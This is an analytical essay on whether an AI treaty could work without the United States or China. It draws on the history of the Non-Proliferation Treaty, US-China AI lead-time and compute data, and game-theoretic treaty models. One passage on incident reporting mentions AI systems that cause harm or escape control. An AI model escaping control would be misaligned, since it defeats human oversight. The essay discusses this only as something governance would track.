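# AI treaties without the United States or China

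## What it means for a leading AI power to stay outside a treaty

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit governments to common rules on how companies and laboratories in their territory build or use AI. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable AI systems may become. Many people who want such a treaty take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) as their model. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international halt to the most advanced AI, ideally with a membership at least as wide as the NPT's.

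The comparison is weakest on which states are missing. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT. They are holdouts, meaning states that stay outside an agreement whose aims depend partly on their conduct, but none of them was a leading nuclear power. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were members from the day the treaty took effect, although China and France stayed out until 1992. The most likely holdouts from an AI treaty are one or both of the frontier powers, the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models.

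Existing proposals mostly assume that both the United States and China will join. The MIRI team expects both to join early and plans mainly for non-parties that have few advanced chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a cap on AI training might end, and assumes that the NATO members and China have all signed. These assumptions are sensible for someone drafting a treaty, but they leave open what an agreement could achieve if Washington, Beijing or both refused to join.

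### The nuclear treaty and the ways of staying outside

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five members that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire them. In return, all members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and to trade in the equipment for it, and all undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that they do not divert civilian material to weapons. The Arms Control Association, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty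 (NPT) at a Glance*, counts 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, and calls this the widest membership of any arms control agreement.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to signal that it intends to join. It then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature, and the state becomes a party, legally bound by the text. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, which has the same effect in one step. Between signature and ratification, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires only that a state not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Even states that have ratified are not bound until the treaty enters into force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union,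 the United Kingdom and forty other signatories, and entered into force on 5 March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature.

A state can therefore be outside a treaty in more than one sense. It can refuse to sign, as India, Pakistan and Israel did with the NPT. They could now join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they would have to give up their weapons, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. A state can also sign but not ratify. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists Egypt as a signatory from the first day, 1 July 1968, but as a party only from February 1981. A state can withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing in January 2003. Or it can stay in and break the rules, as the MIRI team says Iran has done. Iran has been a party since 1970 and denies seeking a bomb.

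The boundaries between these positions are not always clear. In 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice instead of the required three months, arguing that it had served most of the notice period in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal. There is still no definitive legal opinion on whether it left. Iran may yet move from one position to another, since members of its parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The legal difference matters to the remaining members because they can demand inspections of a party that cheats and accuse it of a breach, while a state that never joined has broken no promise to them.

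A party to the treaty may want to leave if it sees a holdout pulling ahead. The Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But the Convention limits this ground to changes that the parties did not foresee. If the United States or China had declined to join from the start, the parties could hardly call it unforeseen when that country moved ahead. An AI treaty without one of them would therefore need its own exit clause. Under the NPT's clause, a state must give three months' notice and describe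 the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. Finke suggests four months for AI, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

### The lead in models

American companies have the best models, and analysts disagree about how far behind the Chinese ones are. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. The usual measure is lead time, the number of months by which the leading country's models are ahead of the next country's. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 through December 2025, when its data end, came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen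 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind.

The July 2026 release of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cast doubt on these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

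Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models on harder tests. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, had it attack a simulated company network for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in browser software to exploit. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Hacking is only one skill, but wider evidence is consistent with these results. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary on the release, put the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

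Reports from the autumn differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that in October a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came fourth in the overall ranking of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. American companies then released stronger models in November. By the end of that month, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Ahmed's reasons include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one.

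Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. When models improve quickly and the top scores are close together, a gap of a few points is consistent with a lag of half a year. A lead of four to nine months fits most of the 2026 evidence, with seven as a reasonable middle figure. This estimate covers only released models, and companies may be holding back better ones.

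The American lead over China is roughly how long the United States could pause its AI progress before China caught up. It also indicates how soon a second country could match a new American capability. Other countries may then get that capability almost at once, because Chinese companies often publish their models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The UK institute's estimate for open models was four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If China stayed outside a treaty, people in every country that joined could still download and run Chinese open-weight models.

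### Compute and money

The American advantage is much larger in resources than in results. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The website *US vs China* cites Epoch AI's March 2025 count, in which computing clusters in the United States were equal to 850,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and those in China to 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The count covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster capacity and is more than a year and a half old, so it supports a rough ratio but not an exact share of world compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also reports a large gap in company spending, with Anthropic alone spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

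Private investment is even more lopsided. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites 2026 AI Index figures of almost $286 billion in American private investment in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure omits much of the money that the state directs, so the true ratio is smaller than the 23 to one these figures imply. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

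China nonetheless produces about three notable models for every five American ones. Caixin Global reports AI Index figures of 50 American models and 30 Chinese. Brookings cites South Korea's science ministry, which counts 59 and 35 for 2025, with South Korea third at eight. No middle power (a state with real economic or technological weight that is not a frontier power) comes near either leader in money or models, but several hold parts of the chip supply chain that both leaders need.

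### The chip supply chain

Very few companies help produce an advanced AI chip. The MIRI team names those at most stages of the supply chain, and Brookings adds the materials that Japan and others provide.

| Link | What it contributes | Main suppliers | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | The layout of the processor | Nvidia, with other American companies | United States |
| Fabrication | Turning the design into working silicon | TSMC, in a couple of plants | Taiwan |
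| Lithography | Machines that print the finest features with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeding data to the processor fast enough | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States |
| Materials | Wafers, chemicals and other inputs | Japanese companies, among others | Japan |

Much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States and China, which would give an agreement without them some leverage. The amount is uncertain because American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, as Brookings points out. This gives the US government some control over machines that never enter the United States. But American chip designers cannot do without Dutch lithography, Korean memory or Taiwanese factories.

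Taiwan also poses a legal difficulty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* records Taiwan's January 1970 ratification only in a note to China's entry. Drafters who wanted a treaty to cover TSMC's factories would have to find a route other than ordinary membership.

China is trying to build every part of the AI supply chain at home. Its self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent. Beijing has sped this up by blocking imports. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Nvidia had not sold any there by late April 2026.

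Chinese AI developers still cannot get enough domestic chips, partly because American restrictions also hold back the factories that make them, Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge told Egypt Independent. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek did not name the chips it used for training in its technical report. China would therefore still be open to pressure through chip restrictions if it stayed outside an agreement, though less so as its own production grows.

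### Agreements with different aims

How much damage an absent frontier power does depends on the agreement's purpose. The MIRI team wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. In its view, one reckless project in a country outside the agreement could cancel out the restraint of every country in it. Finke examines a milder measure, a cap on training compute. This would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap.

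Under less ambitious agreements, governments could adopt common safety tests or just send one another reports of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or escaped control. Twenty governments that shared such reports would learn something from each other even if the United States and China took no part, though they would learn less because the developers of the most capable models would have no duty to report to them. An agreement to share reports would still be useful without a frontier power, whereas a halt may fail.

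## Two nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 to 1992

China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, but its government rejected the treaty when it opened for signature in 1968 and did not join until 1992, the year France also joined. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty, with Britain in a smaller role. These three were its sponsor powers, meaning powerful states that draft a treaty, join it and press others to join and comply.

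The treaty grew quickly without France and China. It took effect with 46 parties in 1970 and had 91 by 1975, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. In June 1991, when France announced that it would join, the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* reported more than 140 signatories. Supporters of an AI treaty without a frontier power could cite this record as a precedent, but whether it is a good one depends on why the absence of France and China did so little damage.

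### How two rivals drafted one text

American worries about the spread of nuclear weapons grew after France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Dalton's *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (2026) describes the dispute in Washington over whether to prevent all further spread, limit it to a few allies or accept it.

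The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan called the Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several NATO countries. Soviet leaders feared any step that would bring West Germany closer to the bomb, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) explains. At the end of 1964, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that Moscow would regard creating the fleet as a hostile act, according to a declassified history from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025). The first American draft of the treaty, in August 1965, still left room for the fleet, and the Soviet delegate in Geneva attacked the draft for that reason. The ACDA history and a longer declassified one released by the State Department (2018) are the fullest accounts of the talks.

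Gromyko and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, found a way around the problem in the autumn of 1966, when Gromyko proposed that the treaty state only what it prohibited, not what it allowed. By December the negotiators had tentatively agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. This ruled out the shared fleet without requiring Washington to renounce it publicly. Moscow did not have to endorse the American bombs already stationed in West Germany under American control, because the text did not mention them. Alberque (2025), in *China's Underwhelming Effort to Undermine NATO's Nuclear Deterrent*, argues that the two governments chose the wording so that these arrangements could continue.

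The Americans had told their allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording, and the West German chancellor publicly attacked the chief American negotiator. To calm the allies, the United States gave the Soviet delegation its written interpretation of the text in April 1967. The Soviet delegate replied that his government would not be bound by one side's interpretation, but he did not reject the interpretation itself. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) judged that a rejection would have wrecked the treaty.

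Inspections caused another long dispute. The European Community already had a nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, which Soviet negotiators dismissed as inspection by allies. When the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts in August 1967, they left the article on inspections blank. They eventually agreed that states could make arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency "either individually or together with other States". Both sides understood that this let Euratom negotiate for its members, although the treaty does not name it. They submitted complete texts in January 1968 and a joint draft in March.

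The United States wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without giving up its arrangements with NATO. American officials thought the Soviet Union had at first mainly wanted more control over West Germany. By January 1968, the State Department believed that Soviet aims had widened, partly because of the Chinese bomb and the 1967 war in the Middle East. It thought Soviet leaders now also wanted fewer nuclear-armed states in regions where a local war could draw in both superpowers.

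This is an American reading of Soviet motives, and historians still disagree about them. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) traces the superpowers' cooperation to their early experience of proliferation and the trouble it caused inside their alliances. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of international relations, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals. On either account, both governments worried about third countries. They kept negotiating through the Vietnam War, which ACDA found affected the talks less than might have been expected.

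### Who had to ratify

The American negotiators proposed that the treaty enter into force once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and some number of other states had ratified it. The Soviet draft had required ratification by the nuclear parties alone, but the Soviet Union accepted the American version. The final text requires forty other ratifications and names the three countries as depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official documents.

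The drafters had good reason not to make the treaty's entry into force depend on France or China. The French foreign minister had told an American ambassador in 1967 that France would not sign, and the Chinese government denounced the January 1968 draft as American-Soviet collusion against China. If all five nuclear powers had been required to join before the treaty took effect, either country could have blocked it by doing nothing. Given when the two actually joined, the treaty would have entered into force in August 1992, more than 22 years later than it did.

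Several other governments wanted a stricter rule, mostly because they did not want to accept limits while their neighbours or industrial competitors remained free of them. The two American histories record these proposals:

| Government | Proposed condition for entry into force |
| --- | --- |
| Italy | Twice as many ratifications, with advanced civil nuclear countries among them |
| West Germany | Ratification by a majority of the 50 countries with nuclear reactors |
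| Spain | 60 ratifications, at least 12 of them from countries with power reactors or usable uranium |
| Brazil, Nigeria and Ethiopia | More than 40 ratifications |

The United States opposed all of these because they could have delayed the treaty. The delay might have been long, since West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands did not ratify until May 1975, and Japan until June 1976. American officials told the Italians they could instead withhold ratification until the states that worried them had joined.

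Similarly, the Soviet negotiator told the Americans privately that West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, had to adhere to the treaty before the nuclear powers completed their own ratification. Moscow agreed to ratify on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed, and the two superpowers deposited their ratifications together on 5 March 1970.

### What France and China did outside

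France had a seat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty but never took part. Its leaders rejected the treaty as an infringement of French independence. They believed the country's survival depended on having its own small nuclear force, separate from the American-Soviet rivalry. But in June 1968 the French delegate told the United Nations that France would behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty". The Los Angeles Times reported that France had voluntarily observed the treaty's conditions since at least 1976, so its conduct in the first eight years is less certain. French observers first attended a meeting of the parties in 1989.

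The Chinese government was not on the Geneva committee, and it did not hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. It called the treaty discriminatory and accused the superpowers of wanting to keep other countries under their protection. Few other governments opposed the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the four votes against, from Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, to Chinese influence.

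China did more harm as a supplier. It gave nuclear assistance to several countries, most importantly Pakistan, which later built its own weapons. Article III of the treaty forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless inspections cover it. China was not a party, so this rule did not bind it. In the 1980s Pakistani suppliers in turn began secretly selling enrichment technology to Iran, according to the Arms Control Association.

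### How the sponsors held the treaty together

The two superpowers could influence most of the countries that were able to build a bomb because those countries relied on one of them for defence. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes the American side as a bargain in which the United States promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they promised not to build their own. When the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson publicly reaffirmed these defence commitments at West Germany's request.

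American officials also dealt with reluctant governments one by one. They assured Italy that the treaty would not stop the United States from supplying fuel for a nuclear-powered warship, and sent experts to Japan, South Africa and Australia to answer questions. The Australians wanted to know how close to a weapon they could legally get, so that they would not be behind if India or Japan suddenly left the treaty. Soviet leaders pressed Romania, their most difficult ally on the issue, at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March 1968 without success, but Romania signed on the first day the treaty was open for signature.

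Taiwan offers the best evidence that a sponsor could limit the damage from a nuclear power outside the treaty. It faced a nuclear-armed China, which was not a member for most of this period, and it had a secret nuclear weapons programme until American pressure stopped it in the 1980s. But sponsors did not always use their influence. In the same decade, the United States overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

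Coe and Vaynman conclude that widespread non-proliferation was possible only because the superpowers together coerced some states, which was feasible because most states complied willingly. Their evidence is the record of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They also conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. The size of the effect is hard to establish, because many of the countries that Kennedy had in mind might never have built a bomb. The need for superpower cooperation is less controversial. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, also argues that this cooperation underpinned the regime and that growing rivalry is now eroding it.

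### Why both joined, and what changed

France and China had both tested bombs before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so they could join at any time and keep their arsenals. The end of the Cold War had weakened France's case for standing apart from the two rival blocs, and President Mitterrand wanted more influence over disarmament. Le Monde observed at the time that joining would put "no new constraint on France."

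The French announcement in June 1991 left China as the only major nuclear power outside the treaty. China's legislature approved membership that December, and the country joined on 9 March 1992, five months before France. Isolation was probably only part of the reason. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, Evan Medeiros's book *Reluctant Restraint* credits years of American diplomacy with helping to persuade Chinese leaders that proliferation was dangerous. China was also becoming more willing to work within international institutions it had once opposed.

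Membership changed Chinese policy more than French policy. China supported the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 and in 1997 joined the Zangger Committee, a group of supplier countries that lists which nuclear exports require inspections (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2018). China also put its export controls into law (Gill and Medeiros, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*). Before the treaty's review conference in 2000, American and Chinese officials met in Beijing to plan for its success, even though their regular talks on non-proliferation were frozen. According to Medeiros (2001), the conference produced the first agreed final document since 1985.

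The change was gradual. *Securing the strength of the renewed NPT*, a law-journal article from the second half of the 1990s, lists Iran, North Korea and Algeria as recent recipients of Chinese nuclear assistance, but says Beijing did not want them to acquire weapons. China accepted the NPT, which restricts who may have nuclear weapons, but according to CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), it has remained reluctant to join American-Russian agreements that limit the size of arsenals, even as its forces have narrowed the gap with theirs.

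### What carries over to AI

The NPT sets no limit on the arsenals of its nuclear-weapon states, beyond the promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. If France and China had joined in 1970, neither would have had to give up any warheads. Their absence mattered mainly because of what they might export. A frontier power's absence would matter for a similar reason if an AI agreement tried only to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more countries. But a halt or a cap on training would restrict the frontier powers' own work, and one that stayed outside could go on doing what the treaty prohibited.

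France's example is relevant to the first kind of agreement because a government that refuses to sign out of pride or a wish for independence may still follow the rules, and the parties can let it join later. But France gave up little by keeping its promise, and it had its own interest in limiting the number of nuclear powers. A frontier power that voluntarily observed a cap on AI training would give up progress that its companies and armed forces want.

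The sponsors' influence over their allies would only partly carry over to an AI treaty. If one of the two frontier powers stayed outside, the other could still press its own allies, but it would have much less influence over countries that depended on the absent power. It would also have less to offer. The American promise to defend West Germany gave the country much less need for a bomb. A country that feared falling behind the absent power in AI would want models as good as that power's, and a sponsor observing a halt could not develop them.

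China is also much closer to the United States in AI than it was in nuclear weapons in 1970. It tested its first nuclear bomb nineteen years after the United States did. In 1965 ACDA argued that China would pose no nuclear threat to either superpower for ten years, even if each of them gave up about 700 aircraft and missile launchers. After China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a committee of the US Congress expected it to have missiles that could reach the United States by the early 1970s, but only enough for a small attack. The United States then had about 1,700 missile launchers in service or under construction. In AI, China is second in the world and about seven months behind the United States. The parties to a halt on AI could not safely wait 22 years for China to join, as the parties to the NPT did.

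Even a small nuclear power could do serious damage by helping another country build a bomb, as China did with Pakistan. Such help went to one government at a time and took years to produce a weapon, while an open-weight model published by a Chinese company is available to everyone at once. However, China is now more exposed to outside pressure in one respect, because its AI companies still cannot get enough advanced chips at home. By 1970 it could make nuclear weapons without foreign suppliers.

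The NPT could not take effect until both the United States and the Soviet Union had ratified it, so it is not an example of a treaty that worked without one of the two leading powers.

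## When one absent state is enough to defeat an agreement

People who doubt that an AI treaty could work often object that a country outside it would simply carry on. The objection is most serious when that country is the United States or China. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A treaty fails in its aim if even one capable state carries on with what the treaty prohibits.
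2. The absent power would carry on.
3. The parties could not stop it, or slow it enough to matter.
4. The parties' restraint would therefore achieve nothing.

If all three premises are true of a state, that state is pivotal, meaning its absence alone prevents an agreement from reaching its aim. The third premise is false of a containable holdout, a state against which the parties can together protect the treaty's aim by denying it materials, monitoring it or pressuring it.

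An absent power's decision to carry on would depend on what its government wants, and the parties' ability to slow it would depend on their hold over its chips, trade and researchers. These are questions of fact that only evidence about the two governments, the chip supply and earlier treaties can answer. The first premise is different because its truth depends mainly on what the treaty is for.

### Weakest links, sums and best shots

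A treaty that makes the world safer provides what economists call a public good, a benefit that no country can keep from the others and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. If n states contribute x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the amount X that all of them enjoy can follow any of these rules:

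- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution helps, whatever the others do.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, so each state has a veto.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides, and the other contributions add nothing.

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) applied these rules to relations between states. Anomaly (2009) gives examples of each in a review. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. A missile system that could deflect an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country can build it for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of many countries' efforts, so a large emitter's absence makes a difference but Monaco's does not.

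Barrett also has a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods that states provide by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example in its summary of Barrett's scheme. A halt to AI development would be mutual restraint too. Within this category, how much damage one absent state does depends on whether each state's restraint is useful by itself or only if every capable state joins in.

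Cooperation on a weakest-link good can still succeed, because a state that wants the good and holds back spoils it for itself as well. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, where each can wait for someone else to act, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

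Weakest-link cooperation is more fragile when nobody knows how much effort is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) had laboratory subjects contribute towards a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty harmed cooperation most under the weakest-link rule, because the others could not make up for one low contributor. In *All It Takes Is One* (2021), an earlier version of the study, non-binding pledges improved the groups' chances of success, especially under that rule.

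A halt to superintelligence would have the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI team's draft treaty, acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. The experiments are only a rough guide to governments, though, since every subject stood to gain if the group reached the threshold. A government that hopes to win an AI race may not want the halt to succeed.

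### Five aims for an AI treaty

These rules give different answers for different AI agreements:

| Aim | Kind of shared good | Does one absent frontier power defeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halting superintelligence | Weakest link, among the states able to build it | Yes, unless the parties can contain that power |
| Limiting misuse of models | Weakest link for open-weight models, closer to a sum for models that companies keep on their own servers | Largely, if its companies publish capable models without effective safeguards; otherwise in part |
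| Keeping humans in military decisions | Sum, since each state that complies removes its own risk of error | In part, and more so if the parties abandon the rule out of fear |
| Sharing incident reports | Sum | No, but reports on some of the most capable models would be missing |
| Safety research | Best shot | No, as long as the absent power's developers use the results |

A treaty against misuse might require companies to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but a criminal needs only one capable model without such safeguards. Companies in the absent country that run their models on their own servers can still refuse dangerous requests and cut off users, and they may do so without a treaty. They can't do so once they have published a model's weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their proposed halt would restrict only further training of published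 models and could not stop people from using them. China's absence would therefore probably weaken a misuse treaty more than America's would, as long as Chinese companies publish more of their best models than American companies do.

Military rules can reduce risk even when only one rival follows them. Suppose that two rivals each have a 2 percent chance of starting a war through an automated system's mistake. If one of them removes its own risk by keeping humans in charge, the combined chance falls from about 4 percent to 2 percent. But a government may not keep to the rule if it expects an enemy's machines to act faster than its own officers. Some agreement is possible even between the United States and China, which agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons.

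Incident reporting is the easiest of the five to start without everyone. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that global coordination is unrealistic while states mistrust each other, and that countries can begin at home, in pairs such as the United States and Britain, or through groups of laboratories. It also notes the common objection that partial schemes risk irrelevance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reporting works only to the extent that it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard.

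For safety research, one good result is enough. If a laboratory in any country found a reliable way to check what goals a model had learned, it could publish the method for everyone. But countries behind the leaders in AI would struggle to make such a discovery if it required access to the most capable models. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Oxford Martin School, stresses the gap between the states that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use what others have built.

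### How far the first premise holds for a halt

The first premise is most plausible for a halt to superintelligence, but even there it depends on how dangerous each project is. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty, catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, stopping one of two projects gains little. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping one would lower the combined risk only from 99 percent to 90 percent.

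At lower levels of danger, one power's restraint could help more. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping one would cut the combined risk almost in half, from 19 percent to 10. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the two countries use similar methods, so a flaw in one project is likely to exist in the other. If the risks were perfectly correlated, stopping one project would not reduce the danger, though it might delay a catastrophe if the project that stopped was ahead.

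The premise is therefore close to true for people who share MIRI's view of the danger. People who think the risk is lower have some reason to value a halt that covers only one of the two powers. But they would still have to ask whether the remaining project was the more reckless one, and what its owners would do if it succeeded.

### Barrett's model of treaties that enforce themselves

Even when every state would gain from an agreement, each may gain more by staying out while the others restrain themselves. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how large an agreement can become when nobody can force a state to join. The simplest version of his model has N identical states. Each gains b for every state that restrains itself, including itself, and loses c if it restrains itself. Barrett assumes that b is less than c, so no state would restrain itself alone, and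 that c is less than Nb, so all would be better off if everyone did.

States first decide whether to join. The members then choose together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone. An outsider never restrains itself, because it would lose c and gain only b. If all k members restrain themselves, each member gets kb − c and each outsider gets kb. The members restrain themselves only if kb is at least c, and the stable agreement has the smallest number of members that meets this condition.

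With ten states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would not go ahead. Four members would each get 0.5. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then give up and the leaver would get nothing. Each of the six outsiders already gets 4 and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so the agreement stops at four members. If all ten states joined, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

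Members might try to hold a larger agreement together by threatening to abandon it for good if anyone left. Barrett argues that they would not carry out a threat that hurts them all, because governments can always meet again and renegotiate. If one of ten members left, the other nine could get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by abandoning the agreement. The leaver knows they would continue, so the threat does not deter it. In a four-member agreement the threat is credible, because the three remaining members would lose by continuing.

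Discouragingly, Barrett finds that agreements attract the most members when states have the least to gain from cooperating. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten states would join, but each would net only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, only two would join, although full cooperation would net each state 8.5. Barrett concludes that the main obstacle to cooperation is getting states to join rather than making members comply.

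This result depends on the model's assumptions. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) showed that much of the pessimism in this field comes from particular assumptions about how fast the cost of each extra unit of effort rises. Under other standard cost functions, a stable agreement can be any size, even when the gains are large. Barrett adds that parties can link an agreement to trade, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by threatening sanctions against countries outside it.

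The model still offers some support for partial agreements. In the ten-state example, the four members produce a total gain of 26 across all ten states, which is 40 percent of the 65 possible under full cooperation. But this assumes that all states are equally important and that an outsider does the members no harm beyond failing to help, and neither is true of AI.

### Unequal states, and outsiders that pull ahead

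Suppose instead that two of the ten states carry out 80 percent of the dangerous activity, in equal shares, and the other eight carry out the rest. Full restraint is still worth 10 to each state, before subtracting what it gives up by restraining itself. If all eight small states restrain themselves and both large ones stay out, each state gains 2. If one large state joins them, each gains 6. When the benefit is the sum of every state's restraint, an agreement without the two large states is worth something, but one large member contributes more than all the small ones together.

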